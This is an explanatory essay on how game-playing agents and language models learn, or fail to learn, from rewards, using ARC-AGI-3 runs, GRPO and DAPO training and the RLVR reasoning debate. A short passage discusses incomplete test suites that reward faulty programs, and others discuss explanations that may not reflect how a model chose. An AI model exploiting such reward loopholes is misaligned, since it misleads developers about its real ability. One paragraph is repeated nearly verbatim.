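The psychologist Abraham Luchins studied a similar habit in people in 1942. He asked them to measure an amount of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, a person can get 100 by filling the largest jar, pouring off 21, and pouring off 3 twice. People who had solved several problems this way tended to keep using the method when a much simpler one was available. With jars that hold 23, 49 and 3 units, the practised method gets 20 as 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, but 23 − 3 is enough.

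In that problem the old method still gives the right answer, so people who keep using it do extra work but get no sign that they should change. In base 9 the familiar method gives a wrong answer, and in ls20 following the rules of Breakout doesn't lead to a win. Luchins's result makes it less surprising that a learner sticks with a familiar method, but it is not evidence that people would stick with one that keeps failing.

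### Useful and harmful analogies

An analogy does little harm if the player soon tests it on something that would come out differently if it were wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the value of a test:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the analogy is right) / P(result if it is wrong).

Suppose a player sees a bar below some coloured blocks and thinks there is a 90% chance that the game is Breakout. The player presses left and the bar moves left. This would happen in Breakout, but also in almost any other game where the player controls the bar, so the probability stays near 90% however often the player moves it.

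Suppose the player thinks that a certain key would launch a ball with probability 0.95 if the game is Breakout and 0.05 if it isn't. The player presses the key once and no ball appears. The odds that the game is Breakout fall from 9 to 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47, which is a probability of about 32%, so Breakout is now the less likely explanation. The person who mistook an object for a Mario pipe made an error that was similarly easy to detect, because trying to use the object as a pipe was enough to refute it.

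Players can also collect evidence without committing to any theory. In Liu and colleagues' recordings, 41% of people's information-seeking actions explored something unfamiliar with no hypothesis in mind, compared with 11% of the models'. The difference may be smaller, because another 36% of the models' actions mixed several purposes. Models that eventually won corrected their mistakes about as reliably as people did. They revised 451 of the 593 false rules they had accepted (76%), and people revised 11 of 15 (73%).

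The number of assumptions an analogy brings also matters. Calling ar25 a mirror game assumes only that when one object moves left, the other moves right. This relation doesn't depend on what the objects look like, and the agent can test it with the next press. Calling the game Tetris assumes falling pieces, complete rows and a way to lose, each of which may be wrong.

ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 read the games at a higher level of abstraction than Opus 4.7, "as objects & systems, not pictures". By the fifth frame of the game ar25, Opus 4.8 had noted that a blue object moved three squares left as an orange one moved three squares right, and that the two were mirror images across column 31. It finished the first level in 24 actions, while Opus 4.7 took 136.

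Conflicting accounts of Opus 4.7 complicate the ar25 comparison. According to the thread, it never put the mirror rule into words, but according to the analysis a month earlier, it had correctly read the mirrored movement by step 4. The two accounts may concern different runs. The contrast is clearer in a second game, dc22. Opus 4.8 worked out by frame 30 that switches connect the parts of a maze, then completed three levels. Opus 4.7 never identified which object it controlled in 295 actions and 17 restarts. Even so, Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% on the semi-private games and misread some of its early wins.

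Later models with much higher scores also described games in more abstract terms. The Decoder reports that Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections. The notes that ARC Prize published from GPT-6 Astra's runs include "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", part of a plan for a game called s5i5. The model identified two mechanisms by their colours, 8 and 10, rather than comparing them to the pieces of a known game. These models improved in many ways at once, and precise notation may be a result of understanding a game as much as a cause of it.

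### Whether the analogy caused the moves

ARC Prize concluded that literal analogies "hijacked action selection", but it did not show that the model would have moved differently without the analogy. It observed only that the model mentioned Breakout and then played badly. The model may have been confused for some other reason and named the most similar game when it had to explain itself. This is a particular concern with GPT-5.5, whose reasoning came from the separate analysis-mode runs.

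Other work suggests that a model's explanations of its play can be a poor guide to how it chose a move. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026), researchers shifted a king or a pawn in 25 chess puzzles. The model's move changed in 96% of the new positions, and the wording of its explanations usually changed too. But in these puzzles the explanations seldom contained enough information to recover the model's move.

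*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) provides a more direct comparison by disguising a game that models know well. In one version, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe, since the numbers can be arranged on a three-by-three board so that every winning line adds up to 15. A second version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total becomes 30.

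Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92% of its reasoning summaries for the first version but only 26% for the second. Yet it chose a best move 99.1% of the time in the second version, compared with 95.6% in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Three of the other five models also played the second version at least as well as the ordinary game, while GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS played it clearly worse.

A model therefore doesn't have to name the familiar game to play well. Rada and Lisý point out that a model may recognise a game without naming it, so the naming rates are minimum estimates of recognition. Their models also received the rules in writing, and a player who has to discover the rules might depend more on an analogy.

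In ARC-AGI-3, an analogy can also affect play even if it starts out as only a description. The model's whole reply is included in its input on the next turn, so once it has written "this is Breakout", it reads that sentence before its next move. Researchers could test the effect by deleting the sentence and checking whether the model moves differently. They could also redraw ls20 to look nothing like Breakout while keeping every rule the same. If the model made the same useless moves in both versions, the resemblance to Breakout couldn't have caused them.

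## How reward changes an agent, and where it fails to

Later experience may correct an agent's false model or mistaken analogy, and in reinforcement learning the obvious source of correction is the reward. But a reward changes an agent only through a particular learning rule, and under each of the common rules a win can leave the agent unchanged or make a mistake more likely to recur.

### Learning from prediction errors

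Agents that train while they play often learn a value V(s) for each state. Many do so by *temporal-difference learning*, a method that Sutton and Barto (2018) cover in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the agent calculates a prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and corrects its estimate by a fraction α of that error, called the learning rate:

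new V(s) = V(s) + αδ.

Suppose an agent is one step from an exit that gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, so V(s′) is 0. If the learning rate is 0.5 and the agent's value estimate starts at 0, its first four wins change the estimate as follows.

| Win | Expected reward before the win | Prediction error | Expected reward after the win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
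| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

Each win halves the error. By the eleventh it is about 0.001, and a success that the agent fully predicts changes nothing.

Psychologists use almost the same rule for animals. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, which *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* calls by far the most influential of its kind, the less an animal expects an outcome, the more it learns from it. The model explains an effect called blocking. If a light already predicts juice perfectly and an experimenter then adds a tone, the animal learns nothing about the tone, because it already expects the juice. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine neurons follow the same pattern: they don't respond when no juice follows a blocked cue, but they do when juice follows it. A reward can also weaken what an animal has learned. *A Unifying Probabilistic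 View of Associative Learning* describes experiments in which two cues that each predicted a reward appeared together. The animal expected twice the usual amount, got the usual amount, and afterwards responded less to both cues.

In the lamp game, an agent that predicts every win from the piece's square has no prediction error left from which to learn about the lamp, like the animal that has already learned to predict the outcome from the light.

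V(s) estimates the return from the agent's own policy, so the error falls to zero once the agent predicts that return accurately. This is the correct result if the agent already plays as well as possible, but it also happens when the agent plays only moderately well. Suppose an agent in the door game habitually steps left before it presses the switch. It wins in six actions instead of four, and with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.59 instead of 0.73. Once it expects 0.59, every error along its route is zero, so it keeps taking the pointless step.

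The agent can still find the better route by experimenting. If it presses the switch on its starting square once, it reaches a state worth 0.81, and the error is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.59, or about +0.14. An agent that has stopped experimenting never gets that error. Without the discount, experimenting wouldn't help either, because both routes would return 1.

Reward also takes time to affect the early moves. If all values start at zero and the agent takes the four-press route each time, the first win changes only the value of the last state before the exit. The second win also changes the value of the state before that, and the value of the starting position doesn't change until the fourth win.

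### Comparing a group of attempts

Many developers train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The training algorithm requires each attempt's *advantage*, which is how much better the attempt turned out than expected. An older algorithm, PPO, calculates the advantage by adding up temporal-difference errors and needs a second estimator to supply the values. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't need that estimator. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath work, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

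In GRPO, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, and each gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of the group takes the place of the expected reward:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

With eight attempts and one success, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The success gets 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.33, or about −0.38. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempt more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

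| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts succeed, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula then gives 0/0, and standard software sets the advantage to 0, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SCOPE-RL*. The same happens if all eight fail. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the group can change the weights only through that penalty.

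Unanimous groups are common. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reports that an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, got either none or all of its eight attempts right on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems. All-correct groups become more common as a model improves. A model that solves a problem half the time gets all eight attempts right in about 0.4% of groups. At a 95% success rate this rises to 66%, and at 99% to 92%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, advises developers to log the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because learning can stop while other measurements still look normal.

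If all eight attempts are correct for good reasons, there is little to learn from them, so an advantage of zero does no harm. But if some are correct by luck, or all eight share a flaw, an advantage of zero does nothing to correct the problem.

### Throwing away unanimous groups

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with dynamic sampling, which draws more problems than needed, discards every group of answers that is all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing until the batch contains only mixed groups. The team trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%. Several other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. Dynamic sampling was added last, so its gain might have been different in another order.

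The method becomes expensive as a model improves. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the average number of attempts it takes to get at least one success and one failure on a problem with success rate p:

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1.

That is 3 attempts at a success rate of 50%, about 20 at 95% and about 100 at 99%. The formula assumes that the developer persists with one problem. Under *DAPO* the developer moves on to others, so the formula overstates the number of attempts needed when the data still contain plenty of difficult problems. Yu and Zhang's team found that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer training steps. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analysed their logs and found that the share of discarded problems rose as the model solved more problems on every attempt, then levelled off because it still solved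 others only some of the time.

Dynamic sampling also changes the balance between reward and punishment. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard problems it amplifies the advantages of wrong answers more than those of right ones. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, a right answer almost always has a wrong one in its group of eight, so the filter hardly affects it. A wrong answer has a right one in its group only about 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, every answer in the group is wrong and the penalty is zero. Removing those zeros makes the average penalty about 3.3 times larger. The model then learns mainly to avoid the wrong answers it has already produced, which is a slow way to find the right one.

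*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a contrary result. With groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the runs with dynamic sampling improved less than the runs without it. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a problem's correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. But the rule in *DAPO* removes whole groups, so the result is more useful as a warning about dynamic sampling than as an explanation of why those runs improved less.

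Other methods try to avoid generating the useless groups. The Thompson-sampled curriculum sorts problems by how often the untrained model solved them, tracks how much the rewards in each category currently vary, and generates attempts where they vary most. *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes any problem that the model solves more than 80% of the time. All of these methods save computation, but none of them lets the model learn anything from eight correct attempts.

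### Learning from groups that all succeed

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the problem in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They trained two small models only on the roughly 4,300 problems that the untrained model had solved eight times out of eight, then averaged their scores on eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

The most successful method tested was to ask the model for wrong solutions on purpose. Two of the eight attempts in each group were deliberate failures, so the six correct ones got an advantage of about +0.58 and the two wrong ones −1.73. The comparison method changes only the arithmetic, by adding two or three imaginary zeros to the list of rewards. This gives all eight correct attempts the same positive advantage without showing the model any mistakes.

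| Training on already solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B, average score | Qwen3-4B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| GRPO with two deliberately wrong attempts | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| GRPO with two imaginary zeros | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| GRPO with three imaginary zeros | 30.70 | 35.87 |

With imaginary zeros, the larger model did worse than under plain GRPO, and with two of them it did worse than with no training. So rewarding every success more strongly doesn't reliably replace the contrast between good and bad attempts. The deliberate failures raised scores by only about 2.5 points, and not on every test. On AIME 2025, for example, the larger model did better with plain GRPO.

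A deliberate failure can show the model what a wrong solution looks like, but it can't show that a solution with the correct answer was unsound. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge for that. When a group contains both correct and incorrect attempts, the system uses the ordinary reward. When the attempts are all correct or all incorrect, the judge compares them in pairs, and the system converts the results into a ranking, much as a chess federation rates its players. To save time, each new attempt is compared only with the current best, middle and worst ones. In all-correct groups, the judge consistently marked down solutions with logical gaps.

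The average score on tests of mathematics, science and programming was 53.9, compared with 46.3 for training on checked answers alone. About 43% of groups went to the judge, and the system needed half as many attempts per training step because it no longer threw those groups away. Using the judge for every group gave 51.6, which suggests that the exact check is better wherever it can tell attempts apart. Some of the gain may have come from the main judge's knowledge of mathematics, since it had 685 billion parameters and the model in training had 8 billion, but smaller judges also beat the baseline.

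Making rewards differ between attempts is easier than making the differences informative. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a method for training robots, tests for this by comparing its own scores with random ones, which also break ties between attempts but contain no information. Other methods give extra credit to tokens about which the model was uncertain. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that this can reinforce errors when the uncertainty comes from confusion. Its alternative estimates whether each token belongs to correct reasoning, and it scored 3.2% higher on average when both methods trained only on unanimous groups.

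### Which steps get the credit

In a mixed group, GRPO calculates one advantage for each whole attempt and applies it to every token, so the mistakes in a successful attempt become more probable along with everything else in it. The problem of working out which steps caused a result is called *credit assignment*.

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. If a model did this in the only successful attempt of eight, crossing out the sixes would get an advantage of +2.65, the same as any sound step in that attempt. On 13/39, the same trick gives 1/9 instead of 1/3, so it would get a negative advantage. Training on many fractions therefore tends to eliminate the trick, while training on a few fractions for which it happens to work would reinforce it. Steps that don't affect the outcome appear in both successes and failures, so their positive and negative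 advantages roughly cancel.

*ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that chose the correct option in a physics question about two pairs of magnets, despite faulty reasoning. The model mistook two facing south poles for a north and a south and concluded that they attracted each other. A checker that grades only the chosen option would have rewarded the whole derivation, including these errors.

Such errors matter most when the same wrong solution passes every time, because training then keeps rewarding it. Random mistakes in the reward average out, and earlier work found that training tolerates a rate of up to 15% with little loss. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied repeated errors in programming, where an incomplete set of tests can consistently accept a faulty program. The share of reward going to such programs stayed flat over 400 training steps, and the models still improved,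 so a loophole in the reward doesn't guarantee that training will exploit it. But these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and with a larger model or a longer run, training might exploit the gaps in the tests more often.

Developers can also reward the steps themselves. In the second stage of SCOPE-RL, a wrong answer gets no reward, and a correct one gets more if a judge finds a high proportion of useful steps and few that are redundant or mistaken. This gives correct attempts different rewards without rewarding wrong answers that are fluently argued. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one set of problems, this stage raised the share of useful steps from 60.7% to 64.5% and shortened the solutions by about a sixth, but accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.4%. An earlier stage, which gave partial credit for intermediate answers on problems the model couldn't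 yet solve, had raised accuracy more, to 65.9% from 55.8% under ordinary GRPO. The improvement in reasoning is less certain than the improvement in accuracy, because a language model also graded the steps in the final evaluation, using the same categories as the judge in training.

*RLVP* (2026) uses a program instead of a judge to check for specific violations along the way, and penalises them. This restores reward differences within unanimous groups, but it works only for faults that someone anticipated.

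### Better reasoning, or only better answers

If outcome rewards strengthen sound and unsound steps alike, training on checked answers may not improve reasoning at all. Yue and colleagues (2025) started a long dispute about this with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them.

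For example, suppose that before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A. Yue and colleagues concluded that the untrained models already had the reasoning seen in the trained ones, and that training makes models more likely to use some of it but causes them to lose some of the rest.

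Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given question. The researchers therefore count an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct.

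They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning under two assumptions. The first is that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, with probabilities α and β (here α is not the learning rate). The second is that the group is large and contains both successes and failures. If a fraction p of the attempts reason correctly, the average advantages are

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ for correct reasoning, and −p(α − β) / σ for incorrect reasoning,

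where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half of the attempts reason correctly, and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. Correct reasoning then gets +0.61 on average and incorrect reasoning −0.61, although the reward never looks at the reasoning. If flawed reasoning reached the right answer more often, the signs would be reversed, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training would then reinforce the flaws.

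Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO outperformed the original model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was less apparent on two easier tests, and it had no lead on a test with many physics questions. A language model with 8 billion parameters graded the reasoning. The researchers had it grade each attempt several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but the result still depends on that model's grading.

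The paper's training run also shows where the theorem stops applying. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning. The theorem's second assumption excludes this situation. When every answer in a group is correct, the advantages are all zero, so the group provides no signal for fixing the flawed reasoning.

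Several later experiments support the critics on particular points. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identified problems that models sometimes answered correctly through poor reasoning, which did not improve during training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, the reasoning contradicted the answer in 6% of cases at training step 60 and 19% at step 140. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that training made neighbouring steps in mathematical solutions fit together better without ensuring that the whole argument was valid. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that training on arithmetic changed which outputs a model produced but not how it represented reasoning errors internally.

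The reasoning may also have little effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting a model's reasoning short at each point and measuring how much the probability of its chosen answer changed. If the answer is already settled after a few words, the rest of the reasoning isn't producing it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less important on 19 of them. On the tasks where reasoning ended up mattering least, training the model to answer without it worked about as well. Reasoning reliably became more important on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer largely solved the problem without reducing accuracy.

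The limit that Yue and colleagues found isn't fixed either. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the edge of its ability, then reinforced what it had learned. With 256 attempts per problem, its success rate rose above the untrained model's. The guidance supplied the new reasoning, so the result is consistent with the claim that outcome rewards alone mostly select from what the model can already do. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists contaminated test data and the choice of starting model among the reasons the studies disagree.

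Overall, the evidence favours a limited version of Wen and colleagues' view. Training on checked answers makes correct reasoning more common where flawed reasoning tends to give wrong answers, but the reward does nothing to remove flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

### Losing what worked

An agent may also find something valuable and then lose it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet et al., 2020) describes two ways this happens to agents that explore large games. The first, *detachment*, is losing track of promising places to explore from. It affects even agents that receive a bonus for visiting new states, because the bonus for a state shrinks with every visit. Suppose such an agent walks halfway down a corridor on the left, then happens to start a new run in the corridor on the right. When it finishes there, it has already used up the bonus for the near half of the left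 corridor, so it has no incentive to cross that half to reach the unexplored part.

In *derailment*, the agent tries to return to an earlier state, but its own exploratory moves take it off the route. If exploration has a 10% chance of changing each move, the agent follows a 50-step route without deviating only 0.5% of the time.

The researchers' remedy, *Go-Explore* (2019), keeps an archive of the interestingly different states it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. Rudakov and colleagues' program for ARC-AGI-3 similarly takes the shortest known route to a screen with an untried action. Both need a good abstraction to decide which states count as different.

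Language models in training can lose a correct solution in another way. If a model solves a problem by a common method in half of its attempts and by a rarer, equally correct method in 1%, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no example of the rare method. The common method keeps getting positive advantages, and since probabilities add up to 1, some of the probability it gains comes from the rare one. *F-GRPO* (2026) is an attempt to prevent this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the same thing happens on problems where the rare method is the only correct one. Groups with no success don't reinforce that method, and updates from other problems, which change the same weights, commit the model to a wrong approach before it has seen the right one often enough.

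A safeguard that keeps training stable can make this worse. PPO and GRPO limit how much an update can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its previous value. As *DAPO* points out, a token with a probability of 0.9 can still rise almost to 1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Raising the limit to 1.28 let rare tokens rise slightly more and kept the model's attempts more varied. Permanently removing mastered problems, as in ReNCE, is also risky, because if later training damages the model's performance on one of them, the rewards won't show it.

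### When the weights no longer change

None of these rules operates while a language model with fixed weights plays ARC-AGI-3, where a win only adds text to the model's input. But the model can in principle learn from a single win, even one it fully expected, by reading its record of the game and working out which moves were necessary. Temporal-difference training, by contrast, needs several wins just to change the value of the opening position.

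A model that reads its own record can in principle learn from a single win, even one it fully expected, by checking which of its moves were necessary. Temporal-difference training, by contrast, needs several wins just to change the value of the opening position.

But a win can be weak evidence about the rules, as in the first level of the lamp game, where both theories predict a win. A model that becomes more confident in "right" after winning there has misread the evidence, and its confidence need not shrink as wins become routine, as a prediction error would. Similarly, ARC Prize concluded from the May replays that a model will carry its misconception into the next level unless it explicitly checks why it won.

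Such a check takes extra actions. In the door game, a player could press the button two extra times before leaving, to see the door shut and open again. If the human baseline were four presses, using six would cut the score for that level from 100% to 44%. In a game of six levels, the first level counts for only 1/21 of the score, so the player would give up about 2.6 percentage points of the game score to learn a rule that the other 20/21 may depend on.

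## Levels won for the wrong reason

ARC Prize illustrated "Solved The Level, Didn't Learn The Game" with two runs by Opus 4.7, one in the game ka59 and one in ar25. The model won level 1 and never finished level 2 in both runs, but it went wrong in quite different ways.

### A false theory kept and a true one lost

The first level of ka59 has two characters and two targets. According to ARC Prize, Opus understood this layout and won in 37 actions, but wrongly believed that a click teleports the active character. In its run of the same game, GPT-5.5 mentioned a second character that the player can switch to. If a click makes the switch, control jumps from one place to another, which is easy to mistake for teleportation, and an agent might finish a short level without discovering the mistake.

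In level 2, the player has to match shapes and push things. Opus instead planned to "click each target to fill it", based on its theory of what clicking does, and never recovered. The Decoder interprets this as Opus treating its earlier win as confirmation of the teleportation theory.

In ar25, objects move as mirror images. Opus had correctly described this by step 4, and it went on to win level 1. Level 2 adds a mirror axis that the player can move, which Opus discovered at step 227. It then drifted to rules the game doesn't have, about punching holes and needing a flip.

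In ka59, Opus kept a false belief that an experiment with the click could have corrected. In ar25, it discovered what it needed to know but did not retain it, so more experiments would have helped only if it had also remembered the result and used it to plan.

ARC Prize explains both runs by saying that the early win hid a flaw in the model's theory. This explanation fits ka59 well. It fits ar25 less well, because Opus's theory of level 1 was correct but incomplete, and Opus later found the missing part itself.

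Opus won with a false theory in ka59 and a true one in ar25, yet its ka59 score was more than 13 times as high (2.04% against 0.15%). RHAE is based on the number of actions, and Opus was much quicker in ka59. If ka59 has six or seven levels, its score implies a human baseline of about 24 to 28 actions for level 1, not far below Opus's 37. In ar25, Opus must have taken several times as many actions as the baseline.

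A month later, ARC Prize reported a similar problem in Opus 4.8. According to its thread, the newer model won more early levels but "misattributed" its wins and then pursued the wrong sub-goal in the next level. In the thread's example, dc22, Opus 4.8 won three levels and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth. It cycled through five theories that contradicted one another and made long runs of identical clicks.

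ARC Prize had already described much the same failure in Opus 4.7's run of ka59, although the thread presents it as one that Opus 4.7 wasn't reaching. The thread's claim is true of dc22, but dc22 is weaker evidence of a misread win than ka59 is. A model might try one idea after another on the fourth level because it had won the first three with a false theory that no longer worked, or because it had understood those three and couldn't work out what was new. Telling these apart would require comparing the model's explanation of its first three wins with the actual rules.

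### How much a win can prove

Bayes' rule shows how much a win should change a player's confidence in a theory. Suppose a player is 70% sure of a wrong theory and gives the right one the other 30%, so the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of the wrong theory. If a win is equally likely under both theories, the odds don't change and the player should still be 70% sure of the wrong one. An experiment whose result has a probability of 0.1 under the wrong theory and 0.9 under the right one divides the odds by 9, to about 0.26 to 1, which lowers the probability of the wrong theory to 21%.

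| What the player sees | Probability under the wrong theory | Probability under the right theory | Belief in the wrong theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A win that both theories predict | 0.9 | 0.9 | 70% |
| A win that is slightly harder with the wrong theory | 0.8 | 1.0 | 65% |
| One good experiment | 0.1 | 0.9 | 21% |
| Two independent experiments of this kind | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3% |

Clicking an empty space in ka59 would be a good test of whether a click teleports the character or switches characters. The character should move to that space if clicks teleport it, and stay where it is if they switch characters.

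A win can raise a player's confidence in a wrong theory even when the player reasons correctly. Suppose the player gives 70% to the wrong theory, 15% to the right one, and 15% to the possibility that it has misunderstood the game completely, in which case it would win only a tenth of the time. If both theories predict a win with certainty, then after winning the player should be 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15 + 0.015), or 81%, sure of the wrong theory. The win makes complete misunderstanding unlikely, and the probability taken from it is divided between the two theories in proportion to what they had before. Greater confidence after level 1 is therefore not always an error, but it is an error to treat the win as evidence against a theory that predicted it equally well.

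Wins on several levels are better evidence than a win on one, because each new level is another chance for a wrong theory to fail. A wrong theory that has an even chance of working on each level would work on all six levels of a game about once in 64 attempts. This is one reason to take the later high scores seriously. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with the provider adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It would be very hard to play the later levels that efficiently with a false theory of the controls.

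Playing to win is usually a *positive test*, the psychologists' term for trying something that should work if your theory is right. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any increasing sequence, but many people thought of something narrower, such as increasing even numbers, and proposed triples like 8, 10, 12. These fitted both rules, so people were always told yes and couldn't tell which rule was right. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have shown them, because it fits only the real rule.

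*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) had language models play 1,200 rule-discovery games of this type, with a second model answering the proposals. The more a player relied on positive tests, the less likely it was to identify the rule. This correlation doesn't prove that the choice of tests caused the failures, but it is what we would expect from Bayes' rule when the true rule is broader than the player's guess. Wrong answers from the second model made almost no difference.

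*Failing to Falsify* (2026) explains that a positive test can also refute a theory when the hidden rule is narrower than the player's. Someone who believes the rule is "any increasing sequence" and proposes 1, 2, 3 gets a "no" if the rule is increasing even numbers. In level 2 of the lamp game, a player who presses A to move right is making a positive test, and the result immediately disproves the theory. An agent has to act where the competing theories predict different outcomes, but it doesn't have to be trying to prove itself wrong.

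### Whether language models learn from reward in context

Even an informative win helps only if the agent uses the information. Researchers study this in language models through *in-context reinforcement learning*, which keeps the weights fixed and adds earlier attempts and their rewards to the model's input. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) defines a setup in which the environment resets after each attempt, its rules stay the same, and the model keeps the record of every attempt. This is easier than ARC-AGI-3 in one respect, because the model retries the same task instead of moving to a new level.

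Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, tested models on sorting text into categories. In one task, the model had to assign each bank customer's question to one of 77 categories and was told after each guess only whether it was right. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

The models learned effectively when the record held only their correct guesses, but not when it held every past guess with its reward. The most stable method showed the model a different random tenth of its past successes with each new question, which made it try more varied answers. Removing or inverting the rewards almost eliminated the improvement. Monea and colleagues concluded that the models could learn from success but had trouble learning from mistakes, at least when they answered without reasoning first.

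A record of successes works well in this task because a correct guess is strong evidence that the category fits that kind of question. A random guess among 77 categories is right only 1.3% of the time. In ka59, the same kind of memory would store the teleportation theory along with the win.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) also reported learning from failures in *Reward Is Enough*. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each problem. It could see all its earlier attempts, with a score from 0 to 3 for each step, and the instructions alternated between trying something new and improving on the best attempt so far. GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, by judging how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24.

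With this method, the model solved 90% of the problems in at least one attempt, compared with 49% when taking the best of 50 independent attempts, and 44% and 47% with two methods in which it criticised its own work in words. In ScienceWorld, a text game about running science experiments, a smaller version of GPT-4.1 did about 20% better with this method than with the alternatives. Results fell when the researchers removed the rewards, so the record of attempts alone didn't account for the improvement.

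A newer study found almost no effect of reward. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks and flipped, randomised or removed the rewards in the record of past attempts. The models improved almost as much as with the original rewards, even when they were instructed to explore or to reason about the rewards. Shuffled or corrupted attempts also worked as well as real ones. The models benefited from the record, but apparently not by working out which attempts had succeeded and why.

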